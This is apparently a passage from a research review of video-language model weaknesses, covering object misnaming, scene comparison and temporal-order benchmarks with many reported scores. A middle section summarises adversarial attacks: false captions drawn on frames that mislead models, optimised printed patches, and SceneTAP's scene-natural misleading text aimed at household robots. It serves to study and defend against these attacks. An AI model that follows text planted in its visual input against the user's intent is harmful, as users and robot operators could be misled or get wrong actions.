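A pair of videos that CLIP rates as highly similar is not necessarily hard for a model. The pairs in *TimeBlind* had an average CLIP similarity of 0.97, and GPT-5 fully solved 45.6% of the most similar 30% and 47.8% of the least similar 30%. However, this comparison covers a narrow range, because nearly all the pairs were very similar.

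VidHalluc used an automatic search to find pairs of videos, but the results needed a lot of checking. GPT-4 identified the actions from existing captions. Four people then removed pairs in which both videos showed the same action, or in which either video showed no clear action or more than one. Nine people checked the automatically written questions and corrected 1,045 of the 9,295. The finished benchmark has 5,002 videos.

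Li, Im and Fazli report that people score 95.1% on yes/no questions about actions, while GPT-4o scores 81.2% and Video-ChatGPT 9.5%. Always answering "yes" would get about 50% of single videos right, so 9.5% makes sense only if the score requires correct answers for both videos, as the description of the test suggests. GPT-4o gets 66.8% on a stricter "pair" score, which probably requires correct answers to both questions about both videos, like the four-answer score in *TimeBlind*, where guessing gets 6.25%.

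## What makes a model misname an object in a video?

A model can misname an object because it gets a poor view of it, or because something else in the video suggests another name. The two causes often combine. A rough way to see how is to treat the setting and the object's appearance as two pieces of evidence:

odds that the object is there = odds from the setting × strength of the visual evidence

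Suppose a toy train stands on an office desk. The office setting alone might put the odds of a train at 1 to 200. If the blurry shape on the desk raises those odds fifty-fold, they are still only 1 to 4, so "no train" remains the better guess. A computer mouse might start at 4 to 1, and equally blurry evidence would raise its odds to 200 to 1. These numbers are invented and models don't explicitly do this calculation, but it helps predict when more frames will correct an error. A second frame from a new angle could raise the odds of a train fifty-fold again, to 12.5 to 1 in favour, while one that looks just like the first would add almost nothing.

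To test whether new views help a model name an object, a researcher can give it one frame, then ten copies of that frame, then ten different frames of the same object. If only the different frames help, the improvement comes from the new views and not from the larger number of visual tokens.

### An object in an unlikely setting

In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in still photographs. In one of their examples, GPT-5 found the mouse in an office but missed a prominent train. In another, it reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

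They started with 50 yes/no questions about objects that fitted their scenes. They then kept each photograph and its right answer but asked about a different object. "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?", with "yes" correct both times. For a photograph of a cow in the countryside, "Is there a truck?" became "Is there a sheep?", with "no" correct both times. Accuracy fell sharply:

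| Model | Answer fits the scene | Answer clashes with the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96% | 58% |
| InternVL3-9B | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 60% |

Object size may explain part of the drop. Li and colleagues argue that low-level visual difficulty can't explain it because the photographs are identical, but the objects differ, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be much smaller than the bat. Their full benchmark of 2,000 questions allows a fairer comparison because it groups the objects present in the photographs by size. GPT-5 found 94.3% of large objects in POPE, an older benchmark whose objects mostly suit their scenes, and 84.3% in ORIC. For small objects, the figures were 78.2% and 67.9%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 10 to 12 percentage points lower on ORIC at every size. The setting therefore seems to matter, but by much less than the 40 points in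 the table.

The closest evidence from videos concerns actions and places. In *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 719 videos of actions in unusual places and 601 of places with nobody in them. Models described people boxing in a library as being in a boxing ring, and reported skiing in a video of an empty snowy mountain. To score on a video, a model had to accept the true label and reject a plausible false one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. VideoChat2, the best of five existing models overall, succeeded on 51.0% of the questions about unusual places and 42.0% of those about the actions in them. Video-ChatGPT scored about 6% on both. All five are older models, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

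The errors occurred even though the videos averaged 17.8 seconds, long enough for several different frames. More frames of the library show more of both the books and the boxing, so they repeat the same conflicting evidence. Extra frames should help most when they show the unexpected object more clearly, for instance when the camera moves closer to the train on the desk.

Newer models may depend less on the background. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) found that every type of model it tested relied on the background to recognise actions, but video-language models relied on it less than action classifiers and CLIP-type models did.

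### Written words that contradict the object

A bottle labelled "milk" usually contains milk, so a model that reads labels will usually be right, but a false label can mislead it. According to *QuISE* (2026), which reviews this research, a 2021 study showed that when CLIP classified a picture, misleading labels could override what the picture showed. A 2022 study traced this to the way CLIP's image encoder mixes written words with visual concepts.

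Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, tested the effect on video. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write false captions and drew them on every frame. One caption claimed that somebody was shaping an omelette with a whisk, and models confirmed the whisk. Other clips carried a true caption or none. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy on clips from one of their three video collections, LLaVA-Video:

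| Model | False captions | All clips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 55.3% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 29.3% |

Gemini's accuracy barely depended on the captions. Qwen3-VL-30B did little better than guessing when the captions were false. If the three kinds of clip were equally common, as the benchmark's description suggests, it must have averaged about 62% on the other two. Qwen3-VL-8B seems to have done almost as badly without false captions as with them, so the captions may not have caused most of its errors.

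Results on a second collection, TemporalBench, give clearer evidence that captions push models towards particular wrong answers. With false captions, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 15.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 12.1%, well below the 25% or so expected from a model that could not make out the scene and guessed. The questions also cover actions, positions and timing, so these rates are not specific to naming objects.

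The caption was on every frame, so extra frames repeated it. A sign that passes through the picture appears in only some frames, so later ones may show the object without the words. But the sampler could still happen to pick frames that show the sign. Similarly, Google's older video service labelled whole clips according to pictures inserted every two seconds.

### A conspicuous printed patch

A false label can also be a real object in the scene, such as a sticker on a cup. Other printed patches carry a pattern an attacker has optimised to cause an error. Unlike an invisible perturbation, a patch can change pixels by any amount, but it covers only a small area. In Jain and colleagues' notation, it has a limit on how many values change (L0) rather than on how far each one changes (L∞). They note that an attacker can add features that draw a model's attention to misleading content, or reduce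 its attention to the real content.

The measured results from physical settings here involve written text. Researchers tested 99 vision-language models on SCAM, a collection that includes photographs of real objects with misleading labels attached. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites an average accuracy drop of 26%. It also describes SceneTAP, a method for choosing words and positions that look natural in a scene, which misled models when its text was placed in real surroundings. The paper's own subject is household robots that handle objects, which could fetch the wrong object if they misread a label.

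The 26% figure can't be applied to optimised patterns because, unlike labels, they don't work by being read. It also doesn't apply directly to video, where the label may be legible in some frames and blurred or turned away in others.

If the patch stays in view, adding frames doesn't reduce its share of the tokens. In Qwen3-VL's grid of 28 × 16 tokens, a patch of 96 × 96 pixels that lines up with the grid fills 9 of the 448 tokens for a pair of frames, or 2%. Over five pairs it fills 45 of 2,240, still 2%. More frames help only if some show the cup without the patch, or at an angle from which the patch loses its effect.

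### Occlusion, unusual viewpoints and damaged pictures

A model may misname an object when the video frames it receives show only an ambiguous or partial view. For example, a cup seen from directly above can look like a bowl. A person watching the video can identify the cup once the camera moves and the handle appears. A model can do the same only if one of its sampled frames shows the handle and it connects the handle with the round shape in earlier frames. If the camera is fixed and a cereal box hides part of the cup, extra frames only repeat the same partial view.

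The broadest recent measurements use still pictures. In March 2026, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of change to pictures, 42 of them at three strengths. They tested 11 open models from four families, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. The main results come from nine of these models on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. Average accuracy fell by these amounts:

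| Change to the picture | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Flipped upside down | 10.3 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 |
| Colour removed | 3.2 |

How bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it will mislead a model. Glass blur moves pixels short distances, as if the viewer were looking through textured glass. Mild glass blur did more harm than heavy JPEG compression, which lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points and the InternVL models' by 0.6. Stronger glass blur often did less harm than mild, possibly because it smooths the displaced pixels into each other.

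Occlusion had a moderate effect. A block over the centre of the picture, at its largest setting, lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by 5.7 points and Molmo2-4B's by 9.0. Rotating the picture by up to 30 degrees was not among the five most harmful changes for any model on MMBench. But neither test isolates object recognition, because the block may not cover the relevant object and rotating a photograph doesn't show an object from a new side.

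The flips may look more harmful than they are, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original answer key even though mirroring a picture changes the right answer to "What is on the left?" Mirroring also makes writing harder to read. Enlarging the picture six-fold caused the largest drops, between 26 and 34 points. Saxena and colleagues blame artefacts from the enlargement, but they don't say whether they cropped the enlarged picture, which would remove most of the evidence, or shrank it back to its old size.

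Removing the pictures altogether lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on average, from about 88% to about 41%, so the models could still answer many questions from the text alone. The 8.1-point drop from mild glass blur is 17% as large.

These results are relevant to video because a video-language model's encoder also works on small patches of each frame. A fault that appears in every frame will probably impair the model too. The effect could be smaller than in a single photograph, since motion blur may spoil one frame but not the next, and the model may be able to identify the object from the clear frame. It could also be larger, since video frames often receive fewer visual tokens than a single photograph, and video compression creates faults that JPEG compression doesn't, such as smears that follow moving objects.

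### Objects that only their use identifies

A plain white block could be soap or an eraser. It is an eraser if rubbing it on paper removes pencil marks, and soap if it foams under a tap. A single frame taken before either event isn't enough to identify it, and extra frames help only if they show the block being used or the result.

A model that doesn't recognize how an object is being used may choose a name that suits the room, such as soap in a bathroom or an eraser in a classroom. *MoHallBench* (2026) tests the reverse inference, in which a model uses a familiar object or place to infer an action that never happens. The model must choose which action involving an object the video shows from four options: the true action, one that people often perform with that object, another action with the same object, and "None of these".

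To find misleading actions for a place, the benchmark uses pointwise mutual information, which compares how common an action is there with how common it is overall:

PMI = log(P(action | scene) ÷ P(action))

If frying makes up 20% of actions in kitchens and 2% of all actions, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is positive, so a kitchen is a reason to expect frying. If talking also makes up 20% of actions in kitchens but is equally common everywhere else, its PMI is zero, because being in a kitchen doesn't make talking more likely.

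There is only indirect evidence that models misname objects that can be identified only by their use. The models score low on manual assembly in *Moment-Video*, and a model that can't tell what a hand did with a part is unlikely to name the part from its use. A later section covers an extreme case, a shape that is visible only through motion.

### Did the encoder lose the object, or did the language model override it?

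A wrong name alone doesn't reveal where the error arose. Jain and colleagues treat the encoder and the stage that combines its output with other inputs as separate weak points, and a researcher can use four tests to tell them apart. Suppose a model says "bowl" when a video shows a cup in a place where people would expect a bowl:

| Test | If the encoder lost the cup | If the language model overrode it |
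|---|---|---|
| Train a simple classifier on the visual tokens | It can't tell cups from bowls | It can |
| Ask for a description before a name | The model leaves out or invents the handle | The model describes the handle, then says "bowl" |
| Blank out the background | The model still can't name the cup | The model says "cup" |
| Change the word on a label | The answer stays wrong with any label | The answer follows the word |

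The first test, called probing, is the most direct. If the model names 60 of 100 cups correctly and a probe identifies 95 from the tokens, then in at least 35 cases the tokens held enough information and the model still got the name wrong. The researcher should train the probe on cups and bowls filmed in the same mix of rooms and test it on new videos, because otherwise it might learn to recognise kitchens instead of cups. Even an accurate probe proves only that the tokens contained the information, and the language model may never have learned to use it.

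Descriptions are easier to obtain but less reliable, because a model can invent details that fit the name it has already chosen. It helps to ask about a detail nobody could guess, such as the colour of a stripe. Qi and colleagues tried a related approach, telling Qwen3-VL-8B to reason through the visual content before answering. This raised its accuracy from 29.3% to 50.7% over all clips, but only from 27.8% to 29.5% with false captions.

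Blanking out the background or changing the label doesn't show whether the error starts in the encoder or the language model. The encoder compares patches with each other, so the setting or a written word can affect the tokens for the cup before the language model receives them. *Not What You Asked For* reports that certain attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's vision encoder pass information about written words into the vector that summarises the whole picture. An answer that follows the label can therefore come from the encoder, and only a probe would show it. When blanking out the background, the researcher should also keep the cup at its original size, because a close crop gives it more visual tokens.

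Retraining experiments also indicate that at least some of the errors arise after the encoder. Bae and colleagues kept the same pre-trained CLIP encoder but changed how the language model handles visual tokens, some of which mainly describe places and others changes over time. Blocking the direct exchange of information between the two groups raised the score on their unusual videos from 42.1% to 45.4%. Renumbering the tokens' positions so that neither group was closer to the question raised it to 57.9%.

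The ORIC photographs suggest that weak visual evidence matters as well. Li and colleagues also tested two object detectors, programs that search a picture for regions matching a word. One of them, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, found 91.7% of the objects that were present, while GPT-5 found 70.9%, so the detector could evidently pick out many objects that GPT-5 missed. But it also reported 44.9% of the absent objects, while GPT-5 reported 11.4%, so part of its advantage came from a greater tendency to report objects as present. Probing a model on the questions it got wrong would separate the two causes better than comparing it with a detector.

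## Why do models fail when asked to compare scenes?

To compare two scenes, a model has to detect a detail in each, match the details and identify how they differ. It can fail at any of these steps. A question that implies a difference can also lead the model to report one that does not exist.

Comparison questions may require a model to find what changed between two clips, such as a mug that is blue in one and green in the other, or to decide whether two shots show the same place, object or person. In one task from *MVPBench* (2026), a model receives a video of a person walking and has to pick out the same person from three other videos by their gait. Comparison questions may also require a model to describe a transition within one video, such as "from a hallway to a bedroom".

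Comparing two videos and comparing two scenes within one video differ less for a model than for a viewer. *A Skill-augmented Agentic Framework and Benchmark for Multi-Video Understanding* (2026) notes that models typically join the frames of several videos into one sequence and have no explicit mechanism for relating the videos. A model therefore receives two clips much as it would receive one clip with a cut in the middle.

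### Where a difference can get lost

The image encoder may turn visibly different frames into nearly the same vectors. CLIP tends to do this with scenes that people would caption alike. In *VidHalluc*, Li and colleagues blame this tendency for many of the errors they found, and they chose their video pairs to exploit it. (*No Place to Hide* describes these pairs as visually similar but different in meaning, which is the wrong way round.)

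A small object adds to the problem if anything averages the vectors. Suppose a mug fills 4 of the 448 visual tokens that Qwen3-VL receives for a pair of frames. Its colour then changes so drastically that those four vectors turn at right angles to their old direction, while the other 444 all keep pointing the same way. The cosine similarity between the old and new averages is still:

444 ÷ √(444² + 4²) ≈ 0.99996

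*VIVID* (2026) gives a real example of a soccer kick clip with a global encoder similarity of 99.83%, although the 15% of patches that changed most differed by 20.4%.

A model may detect the difference between two scenes even when their averages are very similar. Qwen3-VL's language model receives the separate tokens, and the four that show the mug may differ clearly. The average matters more for a model such as Video-ChatGPT, which pools its features. *TimeBlind* also found that the similarity of two whole videos poorly predicted whether GPT-5 could tell them apart.

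Merging tokens across time can erase a difference that the encoder preserved. Suppose a model merges any two neighbouring tokens with a similarity above 0.9, and the tokens for the blue mug and the green mug have a similarity of 0.93. The language model then receives one token that stands for both colours.

Even Qwen3-VL, which merges frames only in fixed pairs, can mix two shots. It samples 40 frames from a 20-second clip and groups them into 20 pairs. A cut at exactly 10 seconds falls between the tenth and eleventh pairs. If the cut comes half a second later, it falls inside the eleventh pair, and each token of that pair combines a square from one shot with the square in the same position in the next. The other 19 pairs each contain frames from only one shot, so this mixing is unlikely to hide a lasting change.

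A model may also fail to recognize an object as the same one after a cut. The mug can reappear in another part of the picture, at a different size and from a different side. In a continuous shot, small movements between frames link the mug's positions, but a cut breaks that link. There is little direct evidence on how often this causes errors. Liu and Lee's cup games show that models can lose track of identical objects even without a cut, so a cut probably makes the problem worse.

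Finally, a model may accept whatever difference the question suggests. The best evidence comes from *VidHalluc*'s questions about actions. LLaVA-NeXT-Video chose the right action from four options 77.6% of the time, but passed only 26.6% of the yes/no tests. Each of these tests asked the same question about two videos, and to pass, the model had to answer "yes" for one and "no" for the other. Guessing would succeed about 25% of the time in either format. Li and colleagues conclude that models struggle to answer "no" when the suggested action resembles the real one. The gap between the two formats was only about ten percentage points for GPT-4o.

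### Noticing that the scene changed

*VidHalluc* also tests scene transitions, with 445 videos averaging 29 seconds. Li and colleagues joined clips of different places to make videos with a scene change and added an equal number of clip pairs without one. The task is to determine whether the scene changes and, if so, name both places.

The score for detecting a change is:

((MCC + 1) ÷ 2)²

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if the answers are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every answer is wrong. A model that always says "yes" has an MCC of 0 and scores 25%. The description score measures how close the model's place names are in meaning to the correct ones. Detection makes up 60% of the overall score and description 40%.

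| Model | Detection | Description | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.2 | 58.7 | 71.6 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 87.4 | 31.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.9 | 52.1 | 64.0 |
| VILA1.5 | 25.0 | 50.1 | 35.0 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 5.1 | 11.7 | 7.7 |

People scored 87.4 overall. They probably lost some points for wording, such as writing "cooking area" instead of "kitchen", even when they were right about the scene.

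Detecting a change and describing it are evidently different abilities. VideoLLaMA2 detected changes better than GPT-4o but named the places much worse. VILA1.5 named the places almost as well as Gemini, yet it answered "yes" to every detection question, so its detection score reflects that bias and can't be used to judge what its encoder preserved. Video-ChatGPT's score of 5.1 corresponds to an MCC of about −0.55, which is worse than ignoring the video would give, possibly because many of its answers did not follow the required format.

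To counter the encoder's bias, Li and colleagues scaled each model's visual features according to which parts of the picture DINOv2 treated as important. Scores for scene transitions rose by only about one point on average. This small gain is weak evidence against the encoder explanation, because scaling features can't restore a difference the encoder already lost. They also point out that DINOv2 favours foreground objects over the setting.

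All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *STEAR* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall *VidHalluc* score of 81.7% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but 8,250 of the benchmark's 9,295 questions concern actions, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model handles scene transitions.

### Finding differences between two clips

Research on describing differences began with still pictures. *Learning to Describe Differences Between Pairs of Similar Images* (2018) used 13,192 pairs of frames from surveillance videos in which objects had moved, appeared or disappeared. *Step Differences in Instructional Video* (2024) extended the task to pairs of videos and trained models to describe, recognise and rank the differences between them.

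Three later benchmarks test general models. *Video Action Differencing* (Burgess, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two people performing the same action. *ViDiC* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires a written comparison of two similar clips. *DELTAVID* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) edits a real clip and tests whether models can identify what changed, where and when.

| Test | Best general model | Human comparison |
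|---|---|---|
| *Video Action Differencing*, choosing between two videos | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57.7% (guessing: 50%) | Two annotators gave opposite labels in 2% of cases |
| *Video Action Differencing*, listing differences | GPT-4o, 41.7% | None in the main results |
| *ViDiC* | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.7% | None on the leaderboard |
| *DELTAVID* | GPT-5, 70.0 | None in the main results |

In the simpler version of the task in *Video Action Differencing*, the model receives a statement such as "the squat is deeper" and decides which of two videos it fits better. Gemini was right 67.8% of the time on the easy actions, such as fitness exercises, but no model did significantly better than chance on the hard ones. The annotators watched the two videos side by side, could step through the frames, and spent about three minutes on each pair. They rarely gave opposite labels, which suggests that careful viewers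 can see the differences, though this rate is not a human test score.

Burgess and colleagues then tested whether the errors came from comparing the wrong moments. They built a system that picks frames from both videos and has GPT-4o compare them. On easy actions, it was right 50.1% of the time with random frames, 62.7% with the frames it picked and 78.6% with frames that people had marked as relevant. On hard actions, even the marked frames gave only 51.0%. Finding matching moments is therefore a large part of the problem for simple movements, but for subtle ones GPT-4o often fails even when given the right frames. The encoder may lose the difference, or the language model may not use it, and the experiment can't separate the two.

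*ViDiC* tests how well a model describes the similarities and differences between two video clips. Most clips are 2 to 12 seconds long. The prompt names general categories to cover, such as background and motion, but no specific differences. An LLM judge, GPT-5 Mini, then answers a checklist of yes/no questions using only the model's description. The revised benchmark has 1,000 pairs of clips and 3,720 checklist items, of which 2,738 concern differences and 982 concern shared features. The model gets credit for a shared feature if it confirms the similarity or doesn't mention the feature.

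Under these rules, a model that wrote nothing would fail every difference item, pass every similarity item, and score about 26% overall. On the *ViDiC* leaderboard, which covers an earlier version with over 4,000 items, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters scores only 19.4%. GPT-4o has the best similarity score, 81.1%, but identifies just 39.1% of the differences, so it may have earned many of its similarity points by leaving things out. Gemini 2.5 Pro identifies 63.7% of the differences and scores 75.3% on similarities.

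The similarity scores also show how often models invent differences. Gemini failed about a quarter of these items, meaning it described a difference where the clips were the same, unless the judge misread its description. The questions did not name a specific change, but asking a model to list differences may itself lead it to report some.

The *ViDiC* scores may overstate how well the leading models perform. Wu and colleagues drafted the checklists from descriptions written by models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Annotators left only 16.3% of the drafted items unchanged, and they removed differences too subtle for people to see. But differences that none of the models noticed may be missing from the checklists.

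*DELTAVID* avoids this problem because software makes each change and records the answer. The software can shift the colour of a small region, make a shape appear, or blur part of the picture for a few seconds. GPT-5 answered 78.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but scored 55.4 for identifying when changes occurred. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on such edits, which raised its timing score from 40.6 to 64.0, above GPT-5's. Its original timing score was therefore below what its design allows. Its score for identifying where changes occurred in the picture stayed near 70. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that inserted shapes and sudden blurs are unlike most changes in real footage.

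### A mug that changes colour during a cut

None of these benchmarks isolates the cause of an individual error, but a researcher could do so with a 20-second kitchen clip. In the first ten seconds, a blue mug stands on a counter beside a kettle. The clip then cuts to a different camera angle, and the mug is green. The researcher asks the model, "Does the mug change colour?"

The researcher also makes two controls. In one, the camera angle changes but the mug stays blue. In the other, the camera doesn't move and there is no cut, but an editing program turns the mug green after ten seconds. Finally, the researcher returns to the original clip and asks about a false change: "Does the kettle change colour?" Each cause predicts its own set of answers:

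| What the model does | Change at the cut | Cut, no change | Change, no cut | False change to the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares correctly | yes | no | yes | no |
| Encodes blue and green alike | no | no | no | no |
| Merges tokens at the same position over time | yes | no | no | no |
| Loses the mug's identity at the cut | no | no | yes | no |
| Accepts any suggested change | yes | yes | yes | yes |

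If token merging causes the error, the model should do better when the video cuts to a new camera angle. The new angle moves the mug to different squares of the picture, so its blue and green tokens no longer share a position and the model doesn't merge them. A model that merges similar tokens wherever they appear could miss the color change with or without a cut. Turning off merging, if the software allows it, would show whether it causes the error.

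Four "no" answers don't prove that the encoder failed, since the model may answer "no" to every question. The researcher should also ask, "Does the mug stay the same colour?", then show the model each half of the clip separately and ask, "What colour is the mug?" If the model correctly answers "blue" and "green", the encoder preserved the colours and the error arose later.

The researcher needs a further check to test whether the model has lost the mug's identity, because it might treat the mug in the two shots as two different mugs, and some viewers might too. A distinctive mark, such as a white star on the mug in both shots, makes it clearer that there is only one mug. The researcher can then ask how many mugs the video shows. For the false change, the researcher could also have the model pick the real change from a list that includes plausible but false ones, as *VDiff-Bench* (2026) does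 for still images.

One clip is weak evidence, because a model that guessed on all four questions would produce one of the four faulty patterns a quarter of the time. If the same pattern appeared in ten different kitchens, with different colours and objects, luck would be a much less likely explanation.

### People miss changes across cuts too

Many viewers would miss the mug's new colour if nobody told them to look for it. Psychologists call this change blindness. In film experiments that Daniel Levin and Daniel Simons published in 1997, most viewers failed to notice when a cut replaced one actor with another. A sudden change in a continuous shot usually attracts the eye, but a cut changes the whole picture at once, so the mug doesn't stand out. To notice the change, the viewer has to remember the old colour and compare it with the new one.

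A clip counts as adversarial only if people interpret it correctly, and here that depends on whether they know the question and can replay the clip. Suppose 35 of 100 people notice the mug's new colour when they see the clip once without knowing the question, while 97 of 100 answer correctly when they know the question and can replay the clip. A model that doesn't mention the change in a general description does no worse than most casual viewers. If the model answers "no" when asked directly whether the mug changed colour, it makes an error that nearly everyone who checks would avoid. If somebody made or selected the clip to cause this error, it is therefore adversarial for the direct question, but not for a request to describe the video.

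Models and people may also miss the change for different reasons. A viewer has to remember the first shot, whereas a model like Qwen3-VL has the tokens from both shots available while it writes its answer. Yang and colleagues found a possible similarity in one example, where Qwen3-VL-8B attended mainly to the person and other prominent areas before training. Training shifted its attention to the region that had changed. One example can't establish that models overlook changes for the same reason as people.

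The human checks in these benchmarks involved careful viewing. The annotators for *Video Action Differencing* knew which differences to look for and could step through the frames. The low scores on this benchmark show that models miss differences people can find by searching, but they don't show how models compare with someone who watches once.

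## Which videos defeat a model's grasp of order, direction and duration?

Video-language models still fail on many short clips when the right answer depends on which way something moves, how fast it moves or how long it lasts. The best models can usually tell an opening door from a closing one and put two events in order. Older models often reported the usual order of events when the video showed an unusual one. Standard benchmarks miss much of this weakness because a model can answer many of their questions with the frames in any order.

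### What each change to a video isolates

Suppose a clip shows a hand dropping a ball and then picking up a cup. A researcher can change what happens over time while leaving most of the visible content alone:

| Change | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Play the clip backwards | Every frame, and which frames are neighbours | Direction of movement, order of events |
| Shuffle the frames | Every frame | Order of events, and all continuous movement |
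| Swap the two events | Movement within each event | Order of events |
| Play the clip faster or slower | Order and direction | Speed and duration |
| Hide a shape in moving noise | The shape, while the clip plays | No single frame shows the shape any more |

Reversing or shuffling a video's frames can test either the questions or the model. If a model still scores well on a benchmark after the frames are shuffled, the benchmark's questions can be answered without knowing the frame order. If reversing a video changes the right answer but the model repeats its old one, the model has failed to use the order.

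An unchanged score on reversed videos can mean that the model ignores order or that the questions don't require it. On *RiskCueBench* (2026), for example, reversing the videos changed scores by only about 0.01, and either explanation is possible. An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If, on 100 questions, reversal made 10 right answers wrong and 9 wrong answers right, the score would drop by only 0.01 even though 19 results had changed.

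### Many benchmark questions do not need time

GPT-4o can answer up to half the questions in two popular benchmarks without any video, as an earlier section described. Feng and colleagues went on to sort all 32,396 questions in seven benchmarks by how GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered them under different conditions:

| Type of question | How the two models answered | Share of all questions | Range across benchmarks |
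|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no video | Both right from the text alone | 23% | 9% to 35% |
| Needs frames, but not their order | Both right before and after two shuffles | 32% | 21% to 38% |
| Needs the order | At least one right before shuffling and wrong after | 15% | 9% to 23% |
| Other | Anything else | 29% | 19% to 47% |

The 15% is a rough estimate. It may be too low, because a question about time that both models always get wrong is counted as "other". It may also be too high, because a model that guesses among four options each time has a 1/4 × 3/4, or 19%, chance of being right before a shuffle and wrong after it. The question would then seem to need the order.

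The number of questions left can also be very small. On the EgoSchema benchmark, only 45 of 500 questions depended on order. LLaVA-Video-7B answered 46.7% of those 45 correctly, and Qwen2-VL-7B answered 37.8%. Feng and colleagues interpret the gap as a weaker grasp of time in Qwen2-VL, but it amounts to only four questions.

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, shuffled the frames of other benchmarks for two versions of LLaVA-OneVision, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They report that both models kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks, although their table lists only eight:

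| Benchmark | Accuracy kept, 7B | Accuracy kept, 72B |
|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 104.4% | 101.4% |
| VideoVista | 100.1% | 100.1% |
| EgoSchema | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| MVBench | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| TemporalBench | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| MLVU | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| TempCompass | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| TVBench | 83.7% | 82.7% |

These percentages understate the harm from shuffling, because guessing earns the same points with or without the right order. The smaller model kept 83.7% of its TVBench score, falling from about 45% to about 38%. If guessing scores about a third, the model's margin over guessing fell from 12 points to 5. TVBench therefore does test models' grasp of time to some extent. Guessing makes little difference to the conclusion for the first few benchmarks in the table, where accuracy hardly changed or even rose.

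### Events in an unusual order

A model can sometimes put events in the right order based on how such events usually go. Ahn and colleagues tested this with videos of everyday procedures, each with three to six events. In one, somebody arranges stones and pine needles for a campfire, lights the needles and looks at the ashes. Three models received each video with a list of captions to put in order. The researchers removed words that could reveal the order, such as "then", from the captions. They also repeated the test with the events in the video rearranged.

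The table shows how often each model got the whole sequence right on the larger of two collections. The last column covers only the videos that a model ordered correctly at first and wrongly after the change:

| Model | Original order | Changed order | Gave the same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 2.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.6% | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.6% | 2.6% | 93.2% |

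On the other collection, the models repeated their old answer in 78% to 91% of such cases. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the models relied on prior knowledge instead of the video. But a model that could not detect the order at all would also give the usual one, so the test doesn't show whether the models detected the new order but ignored it.

Their own benchmark, VECTOR, joins unrelated clips so that the events have no usual order. For example, somebody swimming may be followed by somebody eating spaghetti. GPT-4o listed all four events in the right order in 80.0% of videos and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 78.0%, close to the human score of 85%. With eight events, the two models scored 51.7% and 59.3%, while people scored 80%. Both models could often recover the order of events from a video, which suggests that relying on the usual order caused at least some of their errors on the rearranged procedures.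 The comparison is imperfect because swimming and eating spaghetti look very different, whereas the steps of building a campfire share a setting and objects.

Smaller models also recognised events but failed to put them in order. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision named 81% of the events in four-event videos, but got the whole sequence right only 23% of the time. If its only errors were missed events, each missed independently, it would have got about 0.81⁴, or 43%, of the sequences right. With eight events, the same calculation gives 16%, but the model got 0.3% right.

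Repeated events were difficult even for the stronger models. In one VECTOR task, two actions alternate, a different action interrupts the pattern, and the model has to give the position of the interruption. With three repetitions of the pattern, GPT-4o was right 19.0% of the time, against 14.3% for guessing and 80% for people. When it had to find one named event among eight different ones, it was right 46.0% of the time. Repetition may make it harder to keep track of positions, but the interruption task also required the model to work out which event did not belong.

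### Reversed, mirrored and reordered pairs

DyBench, which Du and colleagues published together with a new training method, has 1,507 pairs of videos in three tasks:

- Reversible changes: the second video is the first one played backwards, so that opening becomes closing.
- Movement direction: the second video is a mirror image of the first, and sometimes also runs backwards.
- Event sequence: both videos contain the same two segments, in opposite orders.

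The table gives pair accuracy, which requires a correct answer for both videos. Each model received 32 frames per video.

| Task | Guessing | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible changes | 11.1% | 70.8% | 66.0% | 92.3% |
| Movement direction | 6.3% | 18.2% | 9.6% | 36.8% |
| Event sequence | 25.0% | 59.7% | 57.0% | 84.3% |
| All tasks | 13.3% | 50.4% | 44.9% | 71.7% |
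| All tasks, frames shuffled | 13.3% | 10.2% | 3.0% | 7.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.3% on reversible changes, which shows that a current model can use the order of frames. With shuffled frames, all three models did worse than guessing, as they would if they tended to give the same answer to both videos.

The low scores on movement direction reflect more than a weak grasp of time. Mirroring flips every frame, so a car that faces left in one video faces right in the other, and a model could often infer its direction from a single frame. Some models may confuse left and right. Many of the videos come from a collection made for tracking objects. If the camera follows a moving car, the car stays near the middle of the picture and only the background shifts.

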